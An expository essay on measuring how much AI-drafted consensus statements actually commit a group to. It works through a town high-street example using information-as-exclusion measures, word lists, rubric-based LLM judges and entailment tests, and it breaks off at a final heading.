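# Measuring vagueness, specificity and informativeness in AI-generated consensus statements

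## What does it mean for a group statement to commit to something?

A consensus statement expresses a position that the members of a group can jointly endorse. Committees and citizens' assemblies have long drafted such statements by hand. In the last few years, researchers have also had large language models write them. The model reads each member's opinion on a question, such as whether the minimum wage should rise, and writes a paragraph meant to represent the whole group. Researchers usually judge the paragraph by endorsement, which is how much the members say they agree with it, most often on a rating scale.

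Endorsement doesn't show how much a group has committed itself to. A statement commits a group to what it rules out or requires, and people can agree strongly with a text that rules out nothing. This problem is older than language models. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 1995 Quebec sovereignty referendum, which failed by about one percentage point on a question whose wording left doubt about what a Yes vote would have mandated. Canada's later Clarity Act lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed question is clear enough before a referendum.

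### How a model arrives at a statement

Each member first writes an opinion in their own words. A model drafts one or more candidate statements from these opinions, and a selection rule picks the candidate with the most endorsement. Members can rate the drafts themselves, as small groups in the UK did in the experiment with the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for finding common ground, or their endorsement can be predicted.

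Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, describe the predictive version as two kinds of query to a model. A discriminative query returns u_i(α), the utility that member i would attach to statement α, which the model extrapolates from that member's earlier answers. A generative query returns a new statement, namely the one that maximises the r-th highest utility in a chosen set of members. With r = 1 the result suits one person perfectly and may be unpopular with everybody else. With r equal to the size of the set, the query looks for the statement whose least satisfied member is as satisfied as possible:

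argmax over α of [ min over i of u_i(α) ]

Fish and colleagues describe this second setting as finding a "lowest common denominator", a phrase that also fits the worry about such systems. Every definite claim in a statement gives people a possible reason to object. A drafter that needs everyone's agreement can look for a claim that everyone accepts or delete the claims that someone rejects, and readers cannot tell from a high rating which it did. A system that selects for endorsement might therefore drift towards statements that commit nobody to anything. This is a hypothesis about how people respond to texts, and the most direct test so far, by Dong and colleagues, did not support it.

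The wording of the rating question may matter as much as the drafting of the statement. Fish and colleagues wanted a short slate of statements that would together represent a population. They considered letting each statement cover only one aspect of a viewpoint, but expected this to produce "vague, inoffensive statements", so they defined utility as how accurately and completely a single statement captures a member's whole view. In their trial on abortion policy, 84 of 100 US residents said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Someone who agrees that abortion policy should be humane could still say that this statement captures almost nothing of their view.

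### A town and its high street

A town has to choose one of ten policies for its high street. One policy is to leave the street open to cars. The other nine are closures, each of which combines a time (weekends only, weekday daytime only, or all week) with an exemption (none, residents and disabled drivers, or deliveries). Five people take part in the discussion:

- Ana accepts any closure.
- Ben accepts a weekend closure with either exemption, but not without one.
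- Chloe accepts a closure at weekends or all week, in both cases only if nobody is exempt.
- Dev accepts only the open street.
- Eli accepts only a weekday daytime closure with deliveries exempt.

No policy is acceptable to more than two of the five. A model that reads their opinions might nevertheless offer any of these drafts:

- A: "The high street should be safe and pleasant for everyone."
- B: "The high street should be closed to cars at some times."
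- C: "The high street should be closed to cars at weekends only."
- D: "The high street should be closed to cars at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers."

Which draft wins depends on what the five take endorsement to mean. Under a lenient rule, each person endorses a statement if it permits at least one policy they can accept. A then gets five endorsements, B four (Dev drops out), C three and D two, which fits the worry. Under a suspicious rule, each person endorses a statement only if they can accept every policy it permits. A then gets no endorsements, since even Ana would have to put up with an open street, while B and C get one each, from Ana, and D gets two. Weakening a statement can never lose supporters under the lenient rule or gain them under the suspicious one. Real people presumably fall somewhere between the two, and we can't determine where by logic alone.

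### Ways of committing to very little

Researchers have not settled on names for these properties. Dong and colleagues point out that work on what they call ambiguity also appears under "vagueness", "specificity" and "concreteness". The properties are distinct, though, and a measure of one can miss another entirely.

A statement is vague when it has no sharp boundary between the cases it covers and those it does not. "Closed to cars at busy times" clearly applies to noon on Saturday and clearly not to 4 a.m. on Tuesday. There may be no answer for 5 p.m. on Thursday, however carefully one reads the statement.

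A statement is ambiguous if it can be read in more than one way. "Closed at weekends or all week without exemptions" could forbid exemptions for both closures, which is Chloe's position, or only for the all-week closure. Each reading has a sharp boundary. Dong and colleagues use "ambiguity" more broadly, to mean disagreement among readers about how a text applies to cases, which vagueness can also cause.

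A statement is general if it covers many options. Statement B is general but not vague in any way that matters here, because anyone can tell which nine of the ten policies are closures.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment. "The council may wish to close the street at weekends, where appropriate" names a specific measure, but a council that never closes the street has not contradicted it.

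A statement has low informativeness when it excludes few possibilities, whatever the cause. For example, all five participants can accept Statement A and still defend their own policy as the one that makes the street safe and pleasant. Generality and hedging are two common causes of low informativeness, and vagueness often accompanies it, as with the word "pleasant".

Specificity is how narrowly a statement picks out particular actions, conditions or quantities. It is easy to confuse with informativeness. "The benches should be dark green and stand four metres apart" is very specific, but it excludes none of the ten policies. A group that cannot agree on cars could fill a page with such details, and a reader who looked only for numbers and concrete nouns would mistake the page for a firm agreement.

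### Information as exclusion

*The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) is a classic source for the idea of measuring a sentence's content by what it excludes. Popper counted a statement as empirical only if observation could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this test, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because nothing could refute it. He also compared theories by how much they rule out, and wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". He pictured the possible events as the radii of a circle and a theory as forbidding some sector of it. The wider the sector, the greater the theory's empirical content, since a theory asserts nothing about the events it permits.

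Popper also saw that forbidden events can't simply be counted, because combining a forbidden event with any other event produces another forbidden event, so every theory forbids infinitely many. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, avoided this problem by using very small artificial languages. Their example is a census of three inhabitants that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person has four possible combinations, so there are 64 complete descriptions of the community. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" is compatible with four of these descriptions, and the 60 it excludes determine its content.

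To get from content to an amount, let m(s) be the share of the possibilities that are compatible with sentence s, with equal weight for each possibility. Carnap and Bar-Hillel offered two measures:

content: cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

information: inf(s) = −log₂ m(s)

The census sentence has m = 4/64, so its content is about 0.94 and its information value is 4 bits. Each bit halves the possibilities.

Both works concern sentences that describe the world, whereas a consensus statement usually recommends something. The transfer takes one change. The possibilities become courses of action, and a statement excludes a policy if adopting that policy would contradict the statement. For the high street this gives:

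| Statement | Policies left | Policies excluded | Content | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "safe and pleasant for everyone" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| B, "closed to cars at some times" | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 bits |
| C, "closed at weekends only" | 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 1.74 bits |
| D, "closed at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers" | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 3.32 bits |

The content column gives the exclusion rate, the share of a listed set of positions that a statement contradicts. It ranks the four drafts in the same order as bits do, but spaces them differently. Going from B to C settles the time of the closure, and going from C to D settles the exemption. Each step leaves a third of the remaining policies, which adds 1.58 bits. But settling the time adds 0.6 to content, while settling the exemption adds only 0.2, because few policies are left to exclude by then. Carnap and Bar-Hillel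 found the same conflict. When someone learns a series of independent facts, the first adds 1/2 to content, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, although each is as new as the one before. They concluded that people mean two different things by an amount of information. For consensus statements, the exclusion rate is suited to measuring how many rival positions are ruled out, and bits to measuring how many separate decisions the group has made.

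Bits do not add up sentence by sentence. "Any closure should be at weekends only" leaves four policies, including leaving the street open, and is worth 1.32 bits. "The street should be closed at some times" is worth 0.15 bits. Together they make statement C, which is worth 1.74 bits, more than their sum. Scoring each sentence separately and then adding or averaging the results therefore gives the wrong commitment for the whole statement.

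A contradictory draft, such as one that promises both to close the street to all cars all week and to keep it open to all cars, excludes all ten policies, so its content is 1 and its information is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, saying that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". Many philosophers have been less satisfied with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes the reply of Luciano Floridi, who counts only true content as information and measures how far a sentence is from the situation it describes, so that contradictions and empty truths both score zero. Floridi's measure does not carry over directly to recommendations, because they have no existing situation to match. Requiring that a statement allow at least one policy is cruder but sufficient. The check is worth making because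 a model that combines everybody's demands could easily produce a contradictory statement.

A high score does not mean that a statement is good. Statement D has the highest score in the table, but it permits only one policy, and three of the five residents reject that policy.

### The score depends on the list

These scores depend on the list of policies as well as the wording. If the town had listed only the times, with four options (open, weekends, weekday daytime and all week), B would rise from 0.15 to 0.42 bits. C and D would tie at 2 bits, because the list would leave out exemptions and settling one would not raise D's score. If the original list instead gained an eleventh policy, to raise the speed limit and remove the pedestrian crossings, statement A would presumably exclude it and no longer score zero.

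The result also depends on how the options are weighted. Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe equal weights as very plausible to untrained common sense and convenient to calculate with, but unacceptable as a final method for learning from experience. In the town example, equal weights give leaving the street open a tenth of the total, although in most towns that is what will happen unless people agree on something else. If the open street gets half of the total weight instead, B carries a full bit of information, which is arguably fairer to a group that has managed to agree on some closure.

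Changing the weights can change the four drafts' scores but cannot reverse their order, because C excludes everything that B excludes, and D excludes everything that C excludes. The order of two statements can change when neither excludes everything the other does. For example, "weekends only" and "weekday daytime only" score the same on the town's list, but a different list or different weights could put either one ahead.

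No list of possibilities is neutral, so someone has to choose one, and scores from different lists are not comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the possibilities for all the sentences of English are infinite, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel avoided this problem only by using a very small language. The obvious source for a list is the positions people have defended on the question. The choice should be made before anyone has seen the statement, because a person who knows the text can build a list that gives it almost any score.

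The calculation also assumes that a statement clearly allows or clearly excludes each policy. An ambiguous sentence has one score for each reading. "Closed at weekends or all week without exemptions" is worth 2.32 bits if it forbids all exemptions and 1.32 if it forbids them only for the all-week closure. A vague sentence has a range of possible scores, depending on where the reader draws the line. Carnap and Bar-Hillel deliberately excluded such matters. Their theory covers what a sentence carries for an ideal receiver with perfect memory and logic. Finding out what actual readers take from it requires asking or simulating them.

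### What makes a measure valid

A measure is valid if it captures the property it is named after, not just something that accompanies it. One sign of validity is agreement between methods that measure the same property in different ways. For example, Dong and colleagues compared two versions of DELTA, their score for how much raters disagree when they apply a text to a set of cases. They scored 20 university speech policies with simulated raters and with people, using 30 human raters per policy. The two rankings correlated at 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and the researchers call this moderate. The comparison tests whether a language model can stand in for people. Because both versions share one definition, even a perfect correlation would not show that disagreement over cases is a good sign of weak commitment. Readers would hardly disagree about which of the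 ten policies Statement B permits, yet it commits the group to little because it excludes only one.

A valid measure should also ignore length and style. The obvious risk with style is that decisive wording will raise the score. Dong and colleagues tested for this with a set of 20 texts in which how clear a text sounds does not match how far raters agree about its application. LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score texts in place of human raters, ranked these texts in nearly the reverse of DELTA's order. Because the set was designed to expose this weakness, the result shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary texts. Length is harder to handle, because a longer statement may really exclude more. A simple check is to add a sentence that excludes nothing, such as "We all care deeply about our high street", and see whether the score changes.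 Dong and colleagues did not control for length when they related ambiguity to support, and they list this as a limitation.

The most demanding test of a score is whether it predicts what happens later. Dong and colleagues report one such test, by Hall and Paschal, on prediction-market contracts. These are bets that pay out if a stated event occurs, so vague wording can lead to disputes over money. A language model scored the contracts against a hand-built clarity rubric, and the scores predicted which contracts traders would later dispute with an AUC of roughly 0.75. This means that, given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the scores ranked them correctly about three times in four. The rubric works for only one kind of contract, and someone would have to build another for town policy.

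Contracts have an advantage over consensus statements from experiments because people have to act on them and the resulting disputes are recorded. If the town adopted statement C, the first dispute might arise when a plumber's van reaches the barrier, because the statement contains nothing about exemptions. A score that predicted such disputes before the vote would be much more credible as a measure of commitment than one that only correlates with other scores. Dong and colleagues leave testing whether DELTA can do this to future work.

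## Can a classifier or a judge tell how specific a statement is by reading it?

The exclusion rate requires a list of policies, and DELTA requires a set of cases and raters to judge them. Having a program, or a reader who knows nothing about the discussion, score the statement would take much less work. The available tools range from word lists to language models with detailed scoring instructions. None of them checks which policies a statement rules out. They rely on features that often go along with commitment, such as concrete nouns or exact figures, so their value depends on how often a statement has those features without committing to anything, or commits to something without having them.

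### Word lists

The simplest tool is a dictionary that gives each word a score. A program looks up the words in a text and averages their scores. For *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) had more than 4,000 people rate English words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The instructions defined a word as concrete if people can directly experience what it refers to, through their senses or actions. For example, one can explain "couch" by pointing to a couch, but needs other words to explain "justice". About 25 people rated each word, and the final list contains the 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions that at least 85% of the raters knew. Köper and Schulte im Walde (2017), in *English Abstractness / Concreteness Ratings*, used a neural network to produce similar scores for three million words and expressions,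 so missing words are now a minor problem.

The ratings are consistent with an older collection, correlating at 0.92 across the 3,935 words that appear in both. But they measure how easily people can perceive something, mostly by sight or touch. "Noisy" scores only 1.69 and "deafening" 1.41, even though the instructions mentioned hearing. The key word in a ban on noisy engines would therefore count as abstract.

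We can roughly estimate how such a list would score the four drafts for the high street by counting the words that can be explained by pointing or demonstrating, then dividing by the total number of words. "Street", "closed", "cars" and "drivers" qualify. Statement A ("safe and pleasant for everyone") scores 1 out of 10, or 0.10. B ("closed to cars at some times") scores 3 out of 11, or 0.27. C ("weekends only") gets the same score as B because "weekends" doesn't qualify, although C excludes seven of the town's ten policies and B excludes only one. D excludes nine but scores only 0.24, since just one of its six extra words qualifies. (Counting "residents" as well would give 0.29.) The sentence about dark green benches four metres apart scores highest, at 0.36, although it excludes no policies. The real ratings are finer than this, but they don't depend on what the town is arguing about either.

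A word's mean concreteness rating can also hide disagreement among raters. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, shows that for nearly every word in the middle of the scale, the mean does not reflect the judgments people made. *Beyond concreteness* (2025) gives "game" and "side" as examples. Some raters think of a physical activity or a surface they can touch, others think of an abstract sense, and the mean falls between the two. Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues, in *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings*, warn that rating words in isolation can mix up their senses in this way, and that metaphors are especially vulnerable. Metaphors are common in political writing. For example, "We should build bridges between drivers and pedestrians" contains a very concrete noun but proposes no policy. This may help explain why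 Dong and colleagues found little relationship between average concreteness and how far people disagreed about what university speech policies allow.

A hedge lexicon works similarly, except that the program counts hedges such as "may" or "where appropriate". Statements A to D contain no hedges, so all four get a perfect score. The count can also mislead when such words are present. "The council may wish to close the street" rules nothing out, but "Residents may drive on the high street at all times" grants a permission that rules out every closure without an exemption for residents. A program needs the rest of the sentence to tell these two uses of "may" apart.

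### Classifiers trained on labelled sentences

Trained classifiers can use that context. People label texts, and a program learns to predict the labels from the wording. The CoNLL-2010 shared task, an academic competition, applied this approach to hedges in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. Dong and colleagues trace related work on ambiguity and specificity from 2014 to 2023. Li and Nenkova (2015) predicted whether a sentence is general or specific. Massey and colleagues (2014) labelled ambiguity in regulatory requirements, and Zhang and Ma (2023) did the same for building requirements. Lebanoff and Liu (2018) looked for vague words and sentences in privacy policies. Most of these systems choose between two labels, though Yeomans (2021) predicted ratings on a scale.

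This work is now mostly of historical interest, because researchers who study group statements have moved on to large language models, but its limits are still instructive. A classifier's accuracy is how often it agrees with annotators, usually on the kind of text it was trained on. An annotator would correctly label "benches should stand four metres apart" as specific, but even a perfectly accurate classifier could not detect that nobody in the town cares about benches. Two labels are also too coarse for comparing serious proposals, since C and D would both be labelled specific.

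A classifier that is very good at finding hedges in research papers could still misjudge them in consensus statements. In a research paper, a hedge such as "may" usually expresses doubt about a fact ("these results may indicate"), but in a consensus statement the same word often leaves someone free to act or not. The classifier's published accuracy on research papers would therefore be a poor guide to how well it works for a town council.

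### A scoring rubric for consensus statements

A researcher can now write down what counts as specific and have a language model apply the definition, instead of training a classifier on thousands of labelled sentences. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used this method on policies that 44 university students wrote about what the US minimum wage should be and whether companies should hire domestic applicants ahead of foreign ones. The students revised their drafts to win as much support as possible from 90 people who had been interviewed on these topics. A language model predicted each person's support from their interview transcript.

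The rubric has four levels of specificity, which Ravi and colleagues adapted from a scheme for coding state laws:

- 0, aspirational: the statement has no policy content and anyone could agree with it, as with "Hiring should be fair to everyone".
- 1, directional: it gives a direction but no details, as with "Minimum wage should be raised".
- 2, specified: it contains at least one concrete parameter, such as a number, a threshold or a condition. "Raise the minimum wage to $15" belongs here.
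- 3, elaborated: it contains several parameters, often dependent on each other, such as a new wage together with the tax that will fund support for small businesses.

The judge has to score a statement's quality independently of its popularity. The rubric gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may win high support but deserves a low score.

Under these definitions, statement A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 2. D also scores 2, even though it contains two parameters, the time and the exemption. To give a 3, the judge has to find that the statement covers how the policy will happen, for example who pays or who enforces it, and D doesn't. The bench sentence scores 2 as well, because it contains a number.

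| Statement | Policies excluded, out of 10 | Share of concrete words | Hedges | Agora specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "safe and pleasant for everyone" | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, "closed to cars at some times" | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| C, "closed at weekends only" | 7 | 0.27 | 0 | 2 |
| D, "closed at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers" | 9 | 0.24 | 0 | 2 |
| "The benches should be dark green and stand four metres apart" | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 2 |

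The rubric does much better than the word list. It puts A, B and C in the right order and gives the empty statement a zero. It fails on the sentence about the benches for the same reason as the other tools. To mark that sentence down, the judge would need to know what the residents disagree about, and the rubric doesn't include that information.

Specificity is only one part of the overall quality score in Agora. The judge also rates validity V (0 or 1, which filters out nonsense), justification J (0 to 2, for giving reasons) and perspective acknowledgment P (0 or 1, for recognising competing concerns). With S for specificity, the formula is:

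Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

This score can rank a statement with less commitment above one with more. "The minimum wage should be $15" has S = 2 but gets nothing for reasons or other perspectives, so Q is 0.22. "The wage should be fair, because workers cannot afford basic necessities, though small businesses have concerns too" has S = 0, but it gives a clear reason and mentions the other side, so Q is 0.67. Reasons and fairness to opponents are good qualities in a policy statement, but anyone measuring commitment should use the specificity score alone.

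Half of the experiment compared students whose interface let them hear interviewees explain their views with a control group that saw only how predicted support was distributed. Both groups ended with predicted support of roughly 70–75%, but the control group's statements had lower overall quality (0.35 against 0.46). About four-fifths of that gap comes from perspective acknowledgment. Specificity was nearly the same in both groups (1.57 for the control group and 1.68 for the other, a difference well within chance), so their similar support can't show whether being specific reduces support. A model also made all the support predictions, and the interviewees never saw the drafts.

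It is also uncertain how far the judge can be trusted. Ravi and colleagues compared the scores of their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with those of two people on only 12 statements, the same 12 that the two people had discussed while revising the rubric. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when raters always agree, was 0.90 for specificity. This shows that the model could apply the finished rubric to the examples used to revise it. New statements would be a harder test, especially if they included confident platitudes and statements that were detailed but irrelevant.

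Wage statements were much more specific than hiring statements, averaging 68 against 44 on a scale of 0 to 100 in the group that could hear explanations. The control group had a similar gap. Ravi and colleagues suggest that the students knew more about the minimum wage. They also note that everyone did the wage task first, so fatigue could have contributed. Another, simpler reason may be that a question about what the minimum wage should be invites a dollar amount, which is enough for a score of 2, while a hiring policy has no such obvious number. Differences in average specificity between topics could therefore reflect the questions more than people's willingness to commit themselves.

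Ravi and colleagues call the dimension in this topic comparison "specificity and actionability". They also provide a judge prompt that combines the two in one score from 0 to 100, defined by how concrete and testable the recommendations are. It would be better to score them separately. Action-guidingness is how far a statement settles what should be done in a concrete case. Anyone can test the bench sentence with a tape measure, but it doesn't help a warden decide whether to let a delivery van through on Saturday. Statement D settles that decision, provided the driver is neither a resident nor disabled. A rating question about action-guidingness should therefore describe the decision. "How clearly does this tell the warden which vehicles to let through?" leaves raters less room to reward irrelevant precision than "How actionable is this?"

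### Do language models rate texts as people do?

A much larger set of human ratings comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduces the DeliberationBank dataset. The researchers asked 3,000 people in the US for their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with a second one.

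Two of the four rating questions, informativeness and policy approval, seem close to measuring commitment, but a summary can score high on both without committing to anything. People rated how much useful information the summary provides and whether they would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions. The other two questions covered neutrality and how well the summary reflected the rater's own view. A summary describes what people think and need not express a position they share. "Most residents want a weekend closure, but a fifth want to keep the street open" would be useful to a council, but it doesn't commit the town to either option. Someone might also approve of a summary simply because it treats both sides fairly.

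The dataset is more useful as a test of LLM judges. When the researchers gave language models the same texts and instructions as the human raters, the models' ratings never had a correlation above 0.4 with people's. Adding examples of human ratings did little for informativeness, where GPT-5 reached a rank correlation of only 0.13 with five examples. The researchers then trained a judge, DeliberationJudge, by fine-tuning a small language model on 80% of the human ratings. It predicts a person's four ratings from the question, that person's opinion and the summary. Its correlation with people was about 0.48 overall, 0.44 for informativeness and 0.38 for policy approval.

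This improvement did not carry over well to new topics. On two questions outside the training data, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlation for informativeness fell from 0.44 to 0.05. The correlation for policy approval was somewhat higher, at 0.23. For a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the same data, the correlation for informativeness fell from 0.15 to about zero. The way the researchers divided the data may explain part of the drop. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers split the ratings at random into training and test sets. Nearly every summary in the test set must therefore also have appeared in training, with ratings from other people. The judge could have learned which summaries people liked without learning what makes a text informative. The 0.05 figure is more relevant to a town with a new question.

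The low correlations may partly reflect differences in what people find informative. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, and if two people with similar opinions would give quite different ratings, no judge could predict them accurately. Averages over many ratings are steadier. When the researchers ranked the five models that wrote the summaries by their average informativeness, DeliberationJudge's scores gave the same order as people's ratings, though there were only five models and DeliberationJudge had been trained on their summaries. Still, an automatic score could be good enough to compare two drafting systems over hundreds of statements but nearly useless for choosing between two drafts.

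DeliberationBank also shows why a detailed text may represent a group poorly. For two of its questions, the researchers collected 1,000 further opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented these self-described minorities less well, by up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for tariffs and about 0.02 for how AI has changed people's lives. The researchers also identified unusual opinions automatically for all ten questions and found an average gap of about 0.04, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups. These figures come from DeliberationJudge, so its errors affect them, but the comparison with random groups makes a systematic gap hard to dismiss. Leaving out Dev, who wants no closure, would make it easier to write a precise statement about the high street, and the specificity score would rise without reflecting the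 omission.

### Length, detail and tone

Length is the most obvious thing that could distort these ratings, in either direction. One student in the Agora control group described making a statement neutral by "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Another student, who had access to the interviewees' explanations, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". A judge would overrate the first approach if it favoured long texts and the second if it favoured short ones.

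D is longer than C because it settles the exemption. Correcting for length statistically, by comparing each score with the one expected for a text of that length, would therefore remove some real commitment along with the padding. The earlier check, adding a sentence that excludes nothing, avoids this problem. The bench sentence makes the check hard to pass because it adds a number and concrete nouns. Another useful edit is to replace "at weekends only" in C with "at some times". This hardly changes the length, but the text now excludes only one policy, so the score should fall sharply.

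Tone needs a similar test. Compare these two sentences:

- "We must guarantee, without exception, a high street that is safe and pleasant for everyone."
- "On balance, we would lean towards closing the high street to cars at weekends only."

The first sentence sounds much firmer, but it is compatible with all ten policies. The second identifies only three of them, though tentatively. Because of the hedge, it commits the town less firmly to adopting one of those three, and whether that matters depends on what the town needs to know. A single commitment score can't separate what a group recommends from how strongly it recommends it, so it makes sense to record the two separately.

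LLM judges can fail this kind of test, as they did on the misleading texts that Dong and colleagues built. Instructions like those in Agora offer some protection, because under its rubric the first sentence above has no parameters and should get a 0, however firm it sounds. An open question about how clear or ambiguous the text is gives the judge no such criterion. Explicit levels don't solve the problem of irrelevant detail, though, because the bench sentence meets the definition of a 2.

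### Predicting disputes from the text

Most of these comparisons treat human ratings as the correct answer, although detail and tone can mislead people too. Hall and Paschal (2026), in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, used a better standard by checking whether anyone later disputed the text. They collected the rules of 10,000 contracts from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. With Claude's help, they listed ten common flaws, such as failing to name a source that will settle the bet. GPT-4.1 scored every contract on each flaw from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe ambiguity).

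Hall and Paschal's instructions to the model first listed specific institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve and FIFA, as examples of good sources. The model relied too heavily on those names and failed to recognise equivalent institutions in other fields, so they replaced the examples with general descriptions. The model had also been too lenient with contracts that could fall back on "a census of credible reporting", so they told it to grade the weakest way of settling the bet that the rules allowed. The same instruction would be useful for consensus statements. For example, "The high street should close at weekends, or at whatever times the council prefers" starts with a specific proposal, but its second half lets the council choose any closure it likes.

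The ten scores had to be combined to predict disputes, so Hall and Paschal trained several statistical models on records of past disputes. The best model was right on about three pairs in four, as reported earlier, and contracts in its worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those in its best. The most important flaws were a vaguely defined core question, uncertainty about which person or thing counts, and no named source to settle the matter. A town could reuse the list of flaws but not the models' weights, because it has no archive of thousands of disputed consensus statements to train on.

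Hall and Paschal note that GPT-4.1's training data may have included some of the disputes, which would make the predictions look better than they are. They plan to test the method on contracts that have not yet settled. They add that some events may be both hard to judge and hard to write rules for. In that case, unclear wording would predict disputes without causing them, and better drafting would prevent fewer disputes than the figures suggest.

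Checking statement D against the list of flaws still reveals real problems. D doesn't define "residents", who could be the people living on the high street or everyone in the town, and it doesn't name anyone to decide who counts as a disabled driver. The town would do well to settle both points before it puts up a barrier. But statement B would probably get a better grade than D, although D excludes eight more policies. A single closure on one Sunday morning would satisfy B, so there is little in it to dispute.

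## Which positions does the statement rule out?

To see how little statement B settles, a reader has to compare it with what the residents want. It rules out only what Dev wants. Computer scientists call this kind of comparison natural language inference. It sorts pairs of texts, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis, into three classes. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, and contradicts it if the hypothesis is definitely incorrect. Otherwise the pair is neutral.

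As a premise, statement C ("closed to cars at weekends only") entails "The high street should be open to cars on Tuesdays" and contradicts "The high street should be closed to cars all week". It is neutral towards "Delivery vans should be exempt from any closure".

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) distinguishes a strict meaning of entailment from a looser one. In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. In language technology, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The strict meaning suits the town's list of ten policies, where a statement contradicts a resident's position if it permits no policy that the resident accepts. Software mostly follows the looser meaning because it learns from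 people's judgments about what they would infer.

### Testing the four drafts

An entailment test starts with a list of positions. The residents' own opinions are the obvious first choice, because the researchers already have them.

The next step is to split each position into single claims. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) used a similar procedure to search company privacy policies for promises contradicted elsewhere in the same policy. Comparing whole passages produced systematic false alarms, such as flagging a promise as contradicting its own restatement. Splitting the passages into statements of about 10 to 30 words removed these errors in the cases Brackin examined, though Brackin gives no error rates.

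Eli's position becomes two claims, "The street should be closed in the daytime on weekdays only" and "Deliveries should be exempt". A position can safely be split at "and", but not at "or". For example, Chloe accepts a closure at weekends or all week. If each option became a separate claim, C would seem to contradict her, although it permits a closure she accepts.

Splitting a position into parts can also hide a conflict. Suppose a draft calls for closing the street either at weekends with residents and disabled drivers exempt, or all week with nobody exempt. A neighbour wants it closed at weekends only, with nobody exempt. The draft is compatible with "weekends only" and with "nobody exempt", but no policy it permits includes both. The test therefore has to be applied to the whole position as well as to its parts.

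The model should judge each pair twice, once with the statement as the premise and once with the position as the premise. Contradiction always holds in both directions, so a person should check any pair for which the model finds it in only one. Entailment can hold in just one direction. D entails that the town will adopt a policy Ben accepts, but Ben's position doesn't entail D, because he would also accept an exemption for deliveries. His position does entail B, so accepting B requires nothing of him that he didn't already want. In terms of these labels, a lenient resident endorses any statement that doesn't contradict their position, while a suspicious one endorses only statements that entail it.

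The neutral label matters because a statement may not address an issue, as C doesn't address deliveries. For the same reason, Dong and colleagues ask raters separately whether a text permits a case and whether it prohibits it. Only contradictions count towards the exclusion rate.

| Statement | Residents contradicted | Exclusion rate, five residents | Lenient endorsements | Exclusion rate, ten policies |
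|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "safe and pleasant for everyone" | none | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B, "closed to cars at some times" | Dev | 0.2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| C, "closed at weekends only" | Dev, Eli | 0.4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| D, "closed at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers" | Dev, Eli, Chloe | 0.6 | 2 | 0.9 |

The rate should be the share of positions ruled out, not the share of claims contradicted. The five residents make about eight claims, and D contradicts four, so counting claims would give 0.5 instead of 0.6. It would also give more weight to a resident who sets out a detailed plan than to one who just wants the street left open.

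Finally, a person should label a sample of the pairs without seeing the model's answers, and the sample should include pairs the model called neutral. Brackin read all 111 contradictions the software had confirmed and found no clear mistakes, but this kind of review can't find contradictions the software missed.

### Why the list needs outsiders

In every row of the table, the contradicted residents and the lenient endorsements add up to five. If people endorse any statement compatible with their view, an exclusion rate based on the participants' own positions is just one minus the endorsement rate. A researcher who compared the two rates would find that less committal statements get more support, but only because the rates must add up to one. Real people don't follow the lenient rule exactly, so the relationship would be weaker in practice, but part of it would still come from how the rates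 are defined.

The list therefore needs positions from outside the group, such as the town's ten policies. C contradicts only one more resident than B does, but it excludes six more of these policies. Rival proposals, statements by other groups and the positions of political parties would also work. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes collecting party positions automatically, by having GPT-4.1 Mini infer each UK party's stance on a set of policy questions from the most relevant paragraphs of the party's documents. Participants have no influence on a list like this, but it will include any mistakes the model makes.

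Including outside positions makes it tempting to pad the list, which would inflate scores. Adding an eleventh policy, removing the pedestrian crossings, was enough to lift A's score above zero, and ten more like it would make A look like a firm commitment. The list should include only positions that somebody seriously defends.

### Would anyone assert the opposite?

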